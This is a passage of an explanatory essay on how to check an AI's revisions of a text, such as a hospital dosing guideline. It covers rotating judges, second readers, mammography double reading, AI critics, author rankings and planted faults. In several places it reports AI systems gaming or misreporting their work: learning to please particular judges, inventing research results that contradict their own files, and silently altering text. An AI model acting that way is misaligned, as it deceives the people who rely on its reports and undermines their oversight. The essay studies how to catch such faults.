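*e*^(0.5*β*) / *e*^*β* = *e*^(−*β*/2)

If *β* is 4, the factor is about 0.14, so the 6 missing conditions in every 200 changes would fall to about 1. With the pharmacist alone, they would stay at about 6. Faults that only one judge overlooks no longer get full approval. But those that only the colleague overlooks now earn 0.5 instead of 0, so a few more of them would survive.

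Changing the judge works only if the AI can't tell who will judge. If the training data include the judges' names, the AI can learn to please each judge separately. Random assignment is also more useful than fixed terms, because an AI that trains only on recent verdicts will adapt to one judge for a year and then to the next. If the aim is to match one person's voice, as with the novelist, averaging over several judges works against that aim.

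With several judges, the hospital can also run the test that Geva and colleagues recommended. It can train the AI on two pharmacists' verdicts, then have a third, whose verdicts the AI has never trained on, judge the AI's changes. If the third approves far fewer changes than the first two, the AI may have learned their tastes or blind spots, or she may simply be stricter. To make the comparison fairer, she can also judge some changes from before the training.

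Rotation can't remove a blind spot that all the judges share, such as an outdated maximum dose that every pharmacist at the hospital learned.

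## What does a second reader who looks for faults add?

Rotation gives each change only one judge, so any fault that judge misses stays in the text. A *second reader* is a person or an AI, other than the author, who judges the same changes independently. An *adversarial second reader* is one whose task is to find faults.

### Why one different reader can be worth more than several similar ones

The pharmacist misses 6 of the 20 faults in the AI's revision. If a second reader also misses 30% of faults, and her misses are unrelated to the pharmacist's, she will overlook 1.8 of those 6 on average. But if neither reader can see 3 of the 6, perhaps because they trained with the same outdated textbook, the second reader will catch 70% of the other 3, and 3.9 faults will remain on average.

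In general, suppose the author misses *m* faults, and *s* of these are invisible to everyone who reads the revision. If each of *k* further readers independently misses a share *r* of the rest, the number of faults left is

*s* + (*m* − *s*) × *r*^*k*

Adding a third reader cuts the remaining faults from 1.8 to 0.5 if the readers share no blind spots, but only from 3.9 to 3.3 if they all miss the same 3 faults. In the second case, adding more readers with the same blind spots can't bring the number below 3, so the hospital would do better to replace the second reader with someone who learned from other sources and can see those 3 faults.

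Readers can also differ in how they search. Stanford AI Lab describes several statistical methods for finding faulty questions in a set of maths problems. Each method flagged different questions, and none found all the faulty ones. In a dosing guideline, a nurse who gives the drugs and a program that compares every dose with a database would probably find different faults than a second pharmacist would.

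### Estimating what both readers missed

If two people read all 200 changes independently, the overlap between their lists of faults gives an estimate of how many both missed. Suppose the pharmacist finds 14 faults, the second reader finds 12, and 8 are on both lists. The pharmacist has found 8 of the second reader's 12, or two thirds. If she finds two thirds of faults in general, there are 21 in total. Together the readers have found 18 different faults, so about 3 remain.

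Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals, and software engineers use it to estimate the defects left after an inspection. It needs only three counts, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains: the defects that only the first inspector found, those that only the second found, and those that both found. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version of the formula that also works when the lists have nothing in common:

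estimated total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of faults that each reader found, and *m* is the number on both lists. For the guideline, the estimated total is 15 × 13 / 9 − 1, or 20.7. The standard error is about 2.4, so the true total could easily be from the 18 already found to about 25. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates, which is more than most hospitals could spare.

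Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. In the case where 3 faults are invisible to both readers, the pharmacist finds 14 of the 17 visible faults, the second reader finds about 12, and about 10 of these are the same. The formula then gives a total of about 17, which leaves about one fault still to find, when the real number is 3.9. The estimate of remaining faults is lowest when the readers are most alike. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists versions of the method that allow for some faults being harder to find than others, but no version can count faults that nobody could have found.

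Invented faults, by contrast, raise the estimate. If the second reader adds 6 mistaken objections to her 12 real ones, the simple calculation gives 14 × 18 / 8, or 31.5 faults, instead of 21. Someone therefore has to check the objections before counting them. The second reader must also judge the changes that the author refused, because a reader who sees only the 177 accepted changes can't find any of the faults that the author caught.

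### Two readers for each mammogram

The largest body of evidence on second readers comes from breast screening. In much of Europe, two specialists examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Neither made the image, so studies of this practice show what a second reader adds but not how an author compares with an outsider.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch screenings in which two radiologists worked without seeing each other's verdicts. The programme recalled a woman if either radiologist wanted it. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, which led to 82 more cancers being found, an increase of 13%, and 530 false alarms. The second readers' additional recalls led to a cancer less often than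 the first readers' recalls did (13% versus 21%).

These figures also give a rough idea of how independent the readers were. Another 162 cancers were found before the next screening, and the programme found 6 by another route. The first readers had found 71% of all 866 cancers, but the second readers found only 33% of the 250 that the first had missed. If the second readers had been equally good and fully independent, they would have found about 71% of those too.

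Many of the remaining cancers were probably not visible. When experts look back at the earlier mammograms, they can see only 20% to 25% of the cancers that appear between screenings, according to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. Similarly, if a new trial has made a dose in a guideline obsolete, a reader who doesn't know about the trial won't find the problem, however carefully they read.

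English screening centres get a better balance between cancers found and false alarms. AHRQ PSNet's *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (2018) summarises an analysis of more than 800,000 mammograms, in which adding a second reader led to more cancers being found and fewer women being recalled for further tests. Arbitration probably explains the difference from the Dutch result. When English readers disagree, a third reader or a group decides, so one reader's suspicion isn't enough for a recall. *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) covers a unit in Northern Ireland where consensus meetings discussed 815 disagreements over two years. The unit recalled 312 of the women, and 40 had cancer. Most of the disagreements were false alarms, but dismissing them all would have meant missing those 40 cancers.

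The second reader's skill matters a great deal. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, two of the eight radiologists specialised in breast imaging, and those two found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught. The right training can matter more than the job title. DOTmed reports that radiographers trained to read mammograms did as well as radiologists in key areas. A copy-editor with no knowledge of drugs could find inconsistent units in the pharmacist's guideline, but would probably miss a wrong dose that looked plausible.

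Second readers may also defer to the first. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the screening of 1.1 million women in England. Among women attending for the first time, when the first reader had recommended a recall, the second reader agreed in 74.7% of cases if she could see that verdict and 69.8% if she could not. When the first reader had seen nothing suspicious, showing the verdict made no difference. Deference could be stronger in a hospital if the first reader wrote the guideline and is the second reader's boss. A second reader should therefore write down her objections before she sees the author's decisions.

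Fatigue seems to do less harm than expected, at least among practised readers. In a randomised British trial with 360 readers, some pairs read each batch of mammograms in the same order and others in different orders, so that the two readers wouldn't both be tired when they reached the same images. Diagnostic Imaging's *Effect of Order of Readings on Breast Cancer Detection Rate* reports that the order made no difference to the number of cancers found. Within batches of up to 60, readers recalled fewer women as time went on but found just as many cancers, according to Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study*. These readers examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, while a pharmacist who checks an AI's revision once a year has had much less practice, so splitting the 200 changes into four batches would be a sensible precaution.

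### Answering the question again

A mammogram reader forms an opinion from the image, but a second reader of a guideline sees a finished sentence and can agree with it without forming her own opinion. One way to prevent this is to have her work out the answer herself.

GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, tested each question on two specialists in its author's field. The specialists gave the author's answer only 65% of the time. In a quarter of the remaining cases, their own comments showed that they, not the author, had made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%, so up to 26% of the questions may have been faulty or ambiguous. The strictest version of the benchmark includes a question only if both specialists answered it correctly, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake.

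Reviewers of another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The research organisation FutureHouse later judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then re-examined all 2,500 questions, passing 668 unchanged, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. They applied a strict standard, and some of the repairs corrected unclear wording or explanations, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of the answers were wrong. But the quick review by a second expert had clearly missed many faults.

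The same method would work for a guideline. Before showing the second reader the AI's sentence, the hospital could ask her for the maximum dose in a patient with poor kidney function. If her answer differs from the sentence, one of them is wrong or the sentence is unclear. This takes much longer than reading. At about 15 minutes per check, roughly what GPQA allowed, 200 changes would take 50 hours. If only 20 of the changes affect a dose, the hospital could check those in five hours.

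The writer and a reviewer can agree and both be wrong, and a later reviewer's objection can come too late for a correction. The first specialist to check one of GPQA's physics questions liked it a lot, although its wording was incorrect. The second pointed out the mistake, but the makers allowed only one revision, after the first check, so the error stayed.

### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

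A reader who is told to find faults might search harder, but their objections may be taken less seriously. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared sincere dissenters with *devil's advocates*, people assigned to argue against a group's view. Sincere dissent prompted more original thinking. People who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed, perhaps because they could dismiss the opposition as an act.

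A critic who is assigned to disagree can still be better than no critic. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation.

These experiments looked at ideas and decisions, not at how many errors people found in a text. Sincerity should matter less when anyone can verify the objection. If the second reader points out that the revision dropped the words "if kidney function is normal", the pharmacist can check, whatever the reader's motives. Sincerity matters more for questions of judgement, such as whether "consider reducing the dose" is too weak. A hospital can get some of both benefits by requiring the second reader to look for faults in every change but report only those she believes are real.

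Without that limit, invented objections could outnumber the real ones. Suppose an adversarial reader catches 70% of the 6 faults that the pharmacist accepted but objects to 10% of the 171 sound changes. The reader would raise about 21 objections, of which 4 would be right. If the AI improves until the pharmacist accepts only one fault, the same reader would raise about 18 objections, and on average fewer than one would be right. The pharmacist would soon learn to ignore the reader. Requiring the reader to state what a doctor might do wrong, and to cite a source if a fact is in dispute, should remove many of the weak objections.

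### AI systems as second readers

An AI can read every change at little cost and has no career to protect. The evidence so far suggests that which model reviews a draft matters more than whether that model wrote it, so a team may have less reason to worry that a model will defend its own work.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* found no sign that models refuse good corrections to their own drafts more often than fresh models do, though it could have missed a difference of less than about 13 percentage points. In its larger comparison, the four models refused between 14% and 18% of the corrections to their own drafts. Fresh models refused between 9% and 44%, depending on which models were judging and whose drafts they judged. The models were mid-range, and the corrections concerned simple rules, such as writing entirely in capitals, so newer models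 might behave differently when judging an argument or a dose.

The AI reviewers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) also differed mainly in severity. Three AI agents wrote 117 research papers and then reviewed all of them. On a scale from 0 to 10, Codex gave an average of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. Kimi Code scored its own papers lowest. Codex rated its own papers a point above Claude Code's, while Kimi Code rated Claude Code's above Codex's. But Codex had invented far fewer results, so its higher rating of its own papers may have been justified. A hospital that uses an AI critic can't learn much from the number of objections alone, because another model might have raised half as many about the same text.

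An AI critic also needs access to the evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested a separate AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts. It approved 76 of 100 papers that a leading conference had accepted, but also 52 of 100 that the conference had rejected. The three agents could open the code and data behind each paper, and their average scores were lower. The researchers checked the papers by hand and found that 77% of those by Kimi Code contradicted its own files. For the guideline, the AI would need the clinical trials and the hospital's list of stocked drugs as well as the text.

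A separate copy of the model that wrote the revision may still miss the same faults. Neither study tested whether a model notices its own faults when nobody has pointed them out. A model from another developer is probably a better second reader, though it may have been trained on much of the same text.

### What happens when experts receive an AI's objections

An AI's objection is useful only if the people who receive it can tell that it is right. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using the records of 45,602 British women. They kept the first radiologist's original verdict, replaced the second radiologist's with an AI's, and had 22 specialists work in pairs to settle the cases that needed arbitration.

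| | Two human readers | One human reader and an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by humans | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Cases sent to arbitration | 3,449 | 5,283 |
| Cancers found, after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Healthy women correctly not recalled, after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

The percentages of cancers found are low because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The AI did about as well as a second radiologist and halved the number of readings, but it sent 53% more cases to arbitration. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, the overall saving is about 40%.

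The AI had flagged many cancers early, but the specialists dismissed most of those warnings. Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI together flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, those shares fell to 9% and 6%. In all, the specialists overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman had cancer.

The specialists often had good reason to doubt the AI's warnings. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place. A critic that reports a fault in chapter 3 when the fault is in chapter 4 will have the same trouble persuading a pharmacist. But in another 24 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the specialists still rejected the warning.

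Experts may examine an AI's opinion more sceptically than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. After accounting for whether the first opinion was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. The radiologists corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew whether the first reader was a human or an AI, and 13.6% when they didn't. But they also dismissed 13 correct warnings from the AI. Final accuracy was lower after an AI reading than after a human one (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

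The opposite danger is relying on the AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies in which readers became much less accurate when an AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. If an AI critic flags no problem with a change, the pharmacist may take that as approval and read less carefully. She can avoid this by recording her own verdict before she sees the AI's response.

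Sánchez also describes a randomised trial of general diagnostic reasoning, which resembles judging a guideline more than looking for tumours does. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a stronger one won't help a doctor who doesn't know when to trust its answers.

AI can also help by deciding where human readers should spend their time. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Lund University explains that, for half of the women, an AI chose which mammograms needed two radiologists and which needed only one, and marked suspicious areas. Sánchez reports that screening in this group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with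 5.0 under ordinary double reading, and took 44% less reading work. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), so the programme doesn't seem to have missed more cancers by using fewer readers.

A hospital could use an AI in the same way, sending any change that affects a dose, a condition or a warning to two pharmacists and the rest to one. But MASAI's AI scored risk with a well-tested method, and nobody has shown that an AI can sort guideline changes as reliably.

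### Who decides when the readers disagree?

The rule for settling disagreements can matter as much as the second reader. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million screenings, found that using an AI as an independent reader changed the number of recalls by between −20% and +90%. Much of the variation came from how often the AI and the radiologists disagreed and how the programme handled those disagreements.

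If the pharmacist and a second reader each independently accept 95% of sound changes and 30% of faults, they will disagree on about 26 of the 200 changes, about 8 of which will be faults. When they disagree, the hospital could keep the original wording, ask a third reader with the same error rates, or let the author decide after reading the objection and writing a reply.

| Rule | Faults that get in | Sound changes lost |
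|---|---|---|
| Author alone, no second reader | 6 | 9 |
| Keep the original unless both accept | 1.8 | 17.6 |
| A third reader decides | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| The author decides after reading the objection | 1.8 to 6 | 0.5 to 9 |

Keeping the original whenever either reader objects lets in the fewest faults but loses the most improvements. This rule works well when the original is known to be safe and the AI's change is optional, such as a shorter sentence, but badly when the change corrects an error. For example, if the guideline's maximum dose is too high, one mistaken objection would leave that dose in place.

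A third reader saves nearly all the improvements but lets in more faults, because 30% of the time he will side with the reader who missed the fault. In the table, he reads the change without help. If he sees the objection, he only has to check whether it is right, which is usually easier than finding the fault. If that cut his misses from 30% to 10%, only 2.6 faults would get in. But the specialists in Warren's study saw the AI's warnings and still dismissed 93 correct ones, so the objection has to be specific enough to check.

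Letting the author decide has the widest range of results. The outcome is at least as good as under any other rule if she judges every dispute correctly, but the second reader adds nothing if she dismisses every objection. Requiring her to reply in writing is meant to make dismissal harder, and it leaves a record that someone else can check. She is least likely to be fair when the dispute is about her own mistake, and a fluent reply could make a wrong rejection look well considered.

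Some disputes can't be settled yet. Zhai and colleagues left open the 689 questions that their experts couldn't settle, and recorded what kind of specialist each one needed. A hospital can't leave a dose blank, but it can mark the sentence as disputed and tell doctors to call the pharmacy until someone with the right knowledge has checked it.

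## What should stay with the author, and what can a team with only one expert do?

A hospital that finds a second pharmacist to judge the revisions still needs the one who wrote the material, because only she knows, for example, why she repeated the kidney warning in six chapters. In many teams, only the author understands the material, so there is no second expert to ask. Such a team has to decide which judgements to leave to the author and find ways to test the rest without another specialist.

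### Authors compare better than they forecast

Knowing what a text is meant to do doesn't make an author a good judge of whether it succeeds. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, asked authors to estimate the chance that it would accept each of their papers. It told them it had accepted about 21% in recent years. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports a median forecast of 70% across 9,907 responses. The conference accepted 25.8%. Forecasts of up to 35% were about right, but above that level, more confident authors had no more success than less confident ones.

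Experience helped only a little. Rastogi and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, with acceptance counted as 1 and rejection as 0. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 25% for every paper would have scored about 0.19. Authors invited to review for the conference scored 0.36, and those invited to oversee reviewers scored 0.33.

The survey covered only about 27% of the possible responses, and some authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked. Authors were also predicting what reviewers would do, which is not quite the same as judging quality. In 7.4% of comparisons between two of their own papers, authors expected reviewers to prefer the worse one.

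Authors with several papers also ranked them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of two papers and rejected the other, the author had preferred the rejected one 34% of the time. Random rankings would give 50%, so the authors' rankings contained some information. But co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed with each other nearly as often, 32% of the time. When a guideline has only one author, there is no second ranking to reveal such disagreement.

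Authors were much less overconfident when asked to compare their own papers. In 2023 another large conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), asked authors how likely it was that the paper they ranked lowest would score at least as high as the one they ranked highest. Their average answer was 36.6%, but it happened to 42.2% of authors (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*).

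The rankings also predicted which papers other researchers would cite. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,527 of the ICML papers for 16 months. Authors' top-ranked papers received 20 citations on average, twice as many as their lowest-ranked ones. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were the first choice of at least one author, but 797 authors did the ranking, so about half of all the papers could have been somebody's first choice. The typical difference was also small. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for top-ranked papers and 6 for the lowest-ranked, so a few highly cited papers account for most of the gap in the averages.

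Excluding self-citations did not change the result. Authors may still have promoted their favourites more, since they had typically posted the papers online months before the count began. Even so, an author's ranking of her own works seems worth having, though her judgment of whether a work is good enough needs a check.

### Letting the author rank while others score

Su (2021), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, proposed a way to use an author's comparisons without relying on her for the scores. He called it the *Isotonic Mechanism*, and it works as follows:

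1. Outside reviewers score each of the author's papers.
2. The author ranks the papers from best to worst, without seeing the scores.
3. Software changes the scores as little as possible so that they fit her ranking.

If *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the reviewers' scores, with the papers listed in the author's order, the software finds the new scores *r*₁, *r*₂, … that minimise

(*y*₁ − *r*₁)² + (*y*₂ − *r*₂)² + …

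on the condition that *r*₁ ≥ *r*₂ ≥ … and so on down the list.

Suppose reviewers give papers A, B and C scores of 6, 7 and 4, and the author ranks them A, B, C. The scores for A and B contradict her ranking, so the software replaces both with their average. The new scores are 6.5, 6.5 and 4, and the sum of squared changes is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Raising A to 7 would also satisfy the ranking, but the squared change would be 1. The total stays at 17, so the author's ranking can shift points between her papers but can't raise all their scores.

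Su proved that an author does best by ranking her papers honestly if three conditions hold. She must know their true order, though an author who is unsure still does best to give her most accurate guess. The reviewers' errors must follow the same pattern for every paper. Her total benefit must be the sum of her benefits from each paper, and each of those must grow at least as fast at high scores as at low ones, so that going from 7 to 8 is worth at least as much to her as going from 6 to 7.

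An example shows why the last condition matters. Suppose the reviewers score three papers correctly at 8, 6 and 4. An honest ranking leaves the scores alone, but if the author swaps the top two papers, the scores become 7, 7 and 4. If a paper's benefit to her is the square of its score, she gets 64 + 36 + 16 = 116 from an honest ranking and 49 + 49 + 16 = 114 from the swap. But suppose she only wants as many acceptances as possible, and the conference accepts every paper above 6.5. Then the swap gets two papers accepted instead of one.

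The author doesn't need to supply a full ranking. Yan, Su and Fan (2025), in *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review*, proved that the same incentive holds if she only names, say, the best third of her papers. They also showed that, for some kinds of score, comparisons between papers are the only questions of the type they studied that she always has reason to answer truthfully. Asking how much better one paper is than another would let her exaggerate.

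### What happened at ICML

At ICML 2023, 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers between them. To test the mechanism, Su and colleagues randomly picked one reviewer's score for each paper, adjusted it to fit the authors' rankings, and compared the result with the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error from 2.57 to about 2, a drop of 19% to 23% depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings.

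The adjusted scores were therefore closer to other reviewers' opinions, which may differ from the paper's quality. Some of the improvement could also come from averaging alone. The software averages scores whenever a ranking contradicts them, which can reduce random error even if the ranking is worthless.

The authors also knew that their rankings would not affect any decision. Only 59.4% said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it counted. Wang and Shi (2025) object in *From Authors to Reviewers* that Su's proof covers a single round of ranking, whereas conferences take place every year and authors can learn what works. They add that authors with only one paper gain nothing. They suggest using reviewers' rankings of the papers they read, alone or together with the authors' rankings. In their main simulation, the typical error was 0.85 with plain averages, 0.79 with authors'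 rankings, 0.75 with reviewers' and 0.71 with both. The simulation assumed that authors always rank their papers correctly, which is optimistic, since co-authors in Rastogi's study disagreed with each other.

Other critics pointed out that a professor might favour a student who needs a job, or exploit the acceptance threshold as in the example above. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, reply that 77% of the ICML 2023 papers had at least one author with several submissions, so the mechanism could apply to most papers. They accept that authors may rank strategically once rankings matter, and recommend using the scores to direct attention rather than to make decisions.

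ICML adopted a cautious version of this for 2026. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the conference flags papers whose scores conflict most with their authors' rankings. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, can then re-examine the reviews or recruit another reviewer. They see how large the conflict is, but not whether the author thinks the paper deserves a higher or lower score. No results from the 2026 trial seem to have appeared yet. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) warns that authors' rankings can't correct for whole research areas where reviewers score more strictly, so that problem would remain even if the trial succeeds.

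### Could an author rank an AI's revisions?

Nobody seems to have tested the Isotonic Mechanism on revisions. The nearest work outside peer review is *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026). In its system, several people compare items, such as the difficulty of delivery routes, and software combines the comparisons into one ranking, giving more weight to reliable people. The software then adjusts a model's scores to fit that ranking. The results were more accurate than those from the people or the model alone. A team with one expert could adjust a model's scores to fit her ranking, but it couldn't weight her judgments by reliability because it has nobody to compare her with.

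For the guideline, the AI could write three versions of the section on kidney disease. Two ward doctors would score each version for clarity, and the pharmacist would rank all three without seeing the scores. If the doctors prefer version B and she prefers A, somebody should ask her why. She may have noticed that B drops a condition, or she may prefer A because it is closest to her old wording. Her original should stay out of the ranking because she has a stake in it.

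Su's proof would not guarantee her honesty here, since the hospital doesn't reward her according to the scores. A ranking also can't show that the best version is safe. If all three versions omit "if kidney function is normal", she can rank them sensibly and still send a dangerous section to the wards.

### Planting faults to see how many she catches

To find out how many faults the pharmacist misses, the hospital can plant some. A *seeded fault* is a known fault that somebody places among the changes on purpose. Suppose a colleague adds 20 of them to the AI's 200 changes, and the pharmacist catches 14. She also catches 14 of the AI's own faults. If she is equally good at catching both kinds, then

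real faults = real faults caught × faults planted / planted faults caught = 14 × 20 / 14 = 20

so she has missed about 6. This is the same arithmetic as the overlap estimate with two readers, except that the list of planted faults takes the place of the second reader.

The estimate is rough because, with 14 catches out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 48% to 85%. That puts the number of real faults anywhere from 16 to 29, so she may have missed as few as 2 or as many as 15. Planting 100 faults would narrow the range to about 18 to 23 real faults if she caught 70 of the planted ones, but a third of the changes she read would be planted. The hospital could instead plant 20 in each of five revisions and combine the results, as long as the AI and her reading habits stay much the same.

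The idea comes from software testing. In 1970 the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg suggested hiding errors in programs to counter programmers' overconfidence. He borrowed it from air defence, where operators watched radar screens for hours and the system showed them artificial aircraft to keep them alert and measure their performance. Weinberg thought the practice would also motivate programmers, who would know that the program contained errors someone else had put there. Harlan Mills of IBM then used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remained in a program.

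The main weakness of planting faults is that they may be easier to find than real ones. A colleague without pharmacy training can change a digit or delete a condition, but would struggle to invent a plausible dose that is wrong only for patients taking a second drug. If the pharmacist catches 70% of the planted faults but only half of the real ones, then the 14 real faults she found are half the total. She has missed another 14, but the hospital will estimate that she missed 6. The best planted faults are therefore copies of real ones, taken from earlier AI revisions or from the hospital's records of medication errors.

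The hospital should also count the results separately for each kind of fault. Suppose it plants ten wrong units and ten missing conditions, and she catches every wrong unit but no missing conditions. The overall rate of 50% would describe neither kind. The formula couldn't estimate how many real conditions are missing, because she has caught no missing conditions, planted or real. But the hospital would have learned that somebody else must check every change to a condition.

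Her refusals need sorting too, because only 14 of the 23 changes she refused were faults. If the hospital counted all 23, it would estimate 33 real faults instead of 20. For each refusal, she should say whether the change would do harm or is only worse written, and someone should check her claims of harm against a reference book where one can settle them. The hospital can also plant changes it knows are right, such as corrections from an official drug reference, and count how many she refuses.

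At 20 seconds each, 20 extra changes add only about seven minutes to the pharmacist's reading. The colleague should plant the faults in sentences that the AI left alone, so that undoing them restores the original text. Undoing them is essential because the pharmacist will have approved some of them. Software should check the final guideline against the list of planted faults before anyone publishes it. The pharmacist should know that the hospital plants faults but not how many, or she might relax after finding the last one. She may still read more carefully than usual when she expects planted faults, so the result applies only to revisions where she expects them.

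### Work that doesn't need an expert

Some of the checking takes patience but no knowledge of drugs. An assistant can spend a full hour on the numbers, while the pharmacist has to think about numbers, wording and patients at once.

| What to check | What an assistant can do | What the pharmacist decides |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and units | List every figure that differs between the old and new versions | Whether the new figure is right |
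| Sources | Open each cited source and find the sentence that supports the claim | Whether the source applies to this hospital's patients |
| The request | Compare the changes with the instructions and list any that nobody asked for | Whether to keep an unrequested change |
| Consistency | Search the other chapters for the old dose or term | Which version should stand |

An assistant who knows that the AI was supposed to shorten sentences can see that it also removed "if kidney function is normal", without knowing whether the condition matters. This check needs only the instruction and the result, so it would also catch the silent alterations that AlShikh found in the Claude models' work.

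A simple program can mark every change that involves a number, a drug name, or a word such as "if", "unless", "not", "or" and "consider", because these changes might alter an instruction. The pharmacist then rules on each marked change separately, even if the AI described it as stylistic in its summary.

The guideline's readers can find sentences that are clear only to their author. For example, a junior doctor can read a new sentence about reduced doses and say what dose they would give a particular patient. If the answer is wrong, the sentence needs work, even if the pharmacist thinks it is accurate.

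An AI could do much of the assistant's work. For peer review, Su and colleagues recommend giving AI "bounded and auditable tasks" while people remain accountable for the final judgement. Finding the sentence in a source that supports a dose is such a task, because the assistant can check the sentence, but judging whether the revised guideline is good is not.

Nobody seems to have measured how many faults this division of work catches in AI revisions. The pharmacist may read less carefully after someone else's check, as she might after an AI critic flags no problem, so the assistant should send her questions instead of approvals. A note such as "The maximum dose is now 800 mg, and the source gives 200 mg" directs her to the dose, which she could skip if the note only said "numbers checked".

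### How much checking is enough?

Extra checks are worthwhile when the harm they prevent outweighs the time they take, which depends on what a fault would do and whether anyone could undo it. A team can also focus its effort where there are signs of trouble. For conferences, Su and colleagues suggest starting with three reviewers per paper instead of four, then adding two for the 30% of papers whose scores conflict most with their authors' rankings and one for the next 40%. The average is still four per paper, so the conference does no more work.

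For a blog post, the author can usually decide alone. She should look through the list of changes and then read the new version once from start to finish. If she misses a fault, a reader will probably point it out, and she can correct it in a minute. Planting faults to test whether she catches them would take longer than fixing the ones she missed. But she should check any claim about a named person against the source, because others may copy a mistake before she corrects it.

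A textbook chapter stays in print for years, and its readers are the least able to spot a mistake. But publishing is slow enough that the author can put the chapter away for a few weeks, then compare the versions without knowing which is which. Meanwhile, an assistant can check the cross-references, and a former student can work through the exercises to check that the answers are still right. Planting faults in one chapter and seeing whether these checks catch them would show whether the other chapters need a second expert. The author should keep the final say on the order of topics, the choice of examples and the tone, because another expert's preferences on these would be no more correct than hers.

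An error in the dosing guideline is harder to undo than one in the blog post. The hospital can change the page on its internal website at any time, but it can't take back a dose that a patient has already received. The author can decide alone on layout and on wording that changes no instruction. A second pharmacist should review all other proposed changes, including those she refused, even if the hospital has to pay one from elsewhere for a few hours.

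If the hospital can't find another reviewer in time, it can limit the AI's revision to wording and layout, and have the software block any edit to a number or a condition. The AI can still list doses that may be out of date, and the hospital can check each one with a regional drug information service.
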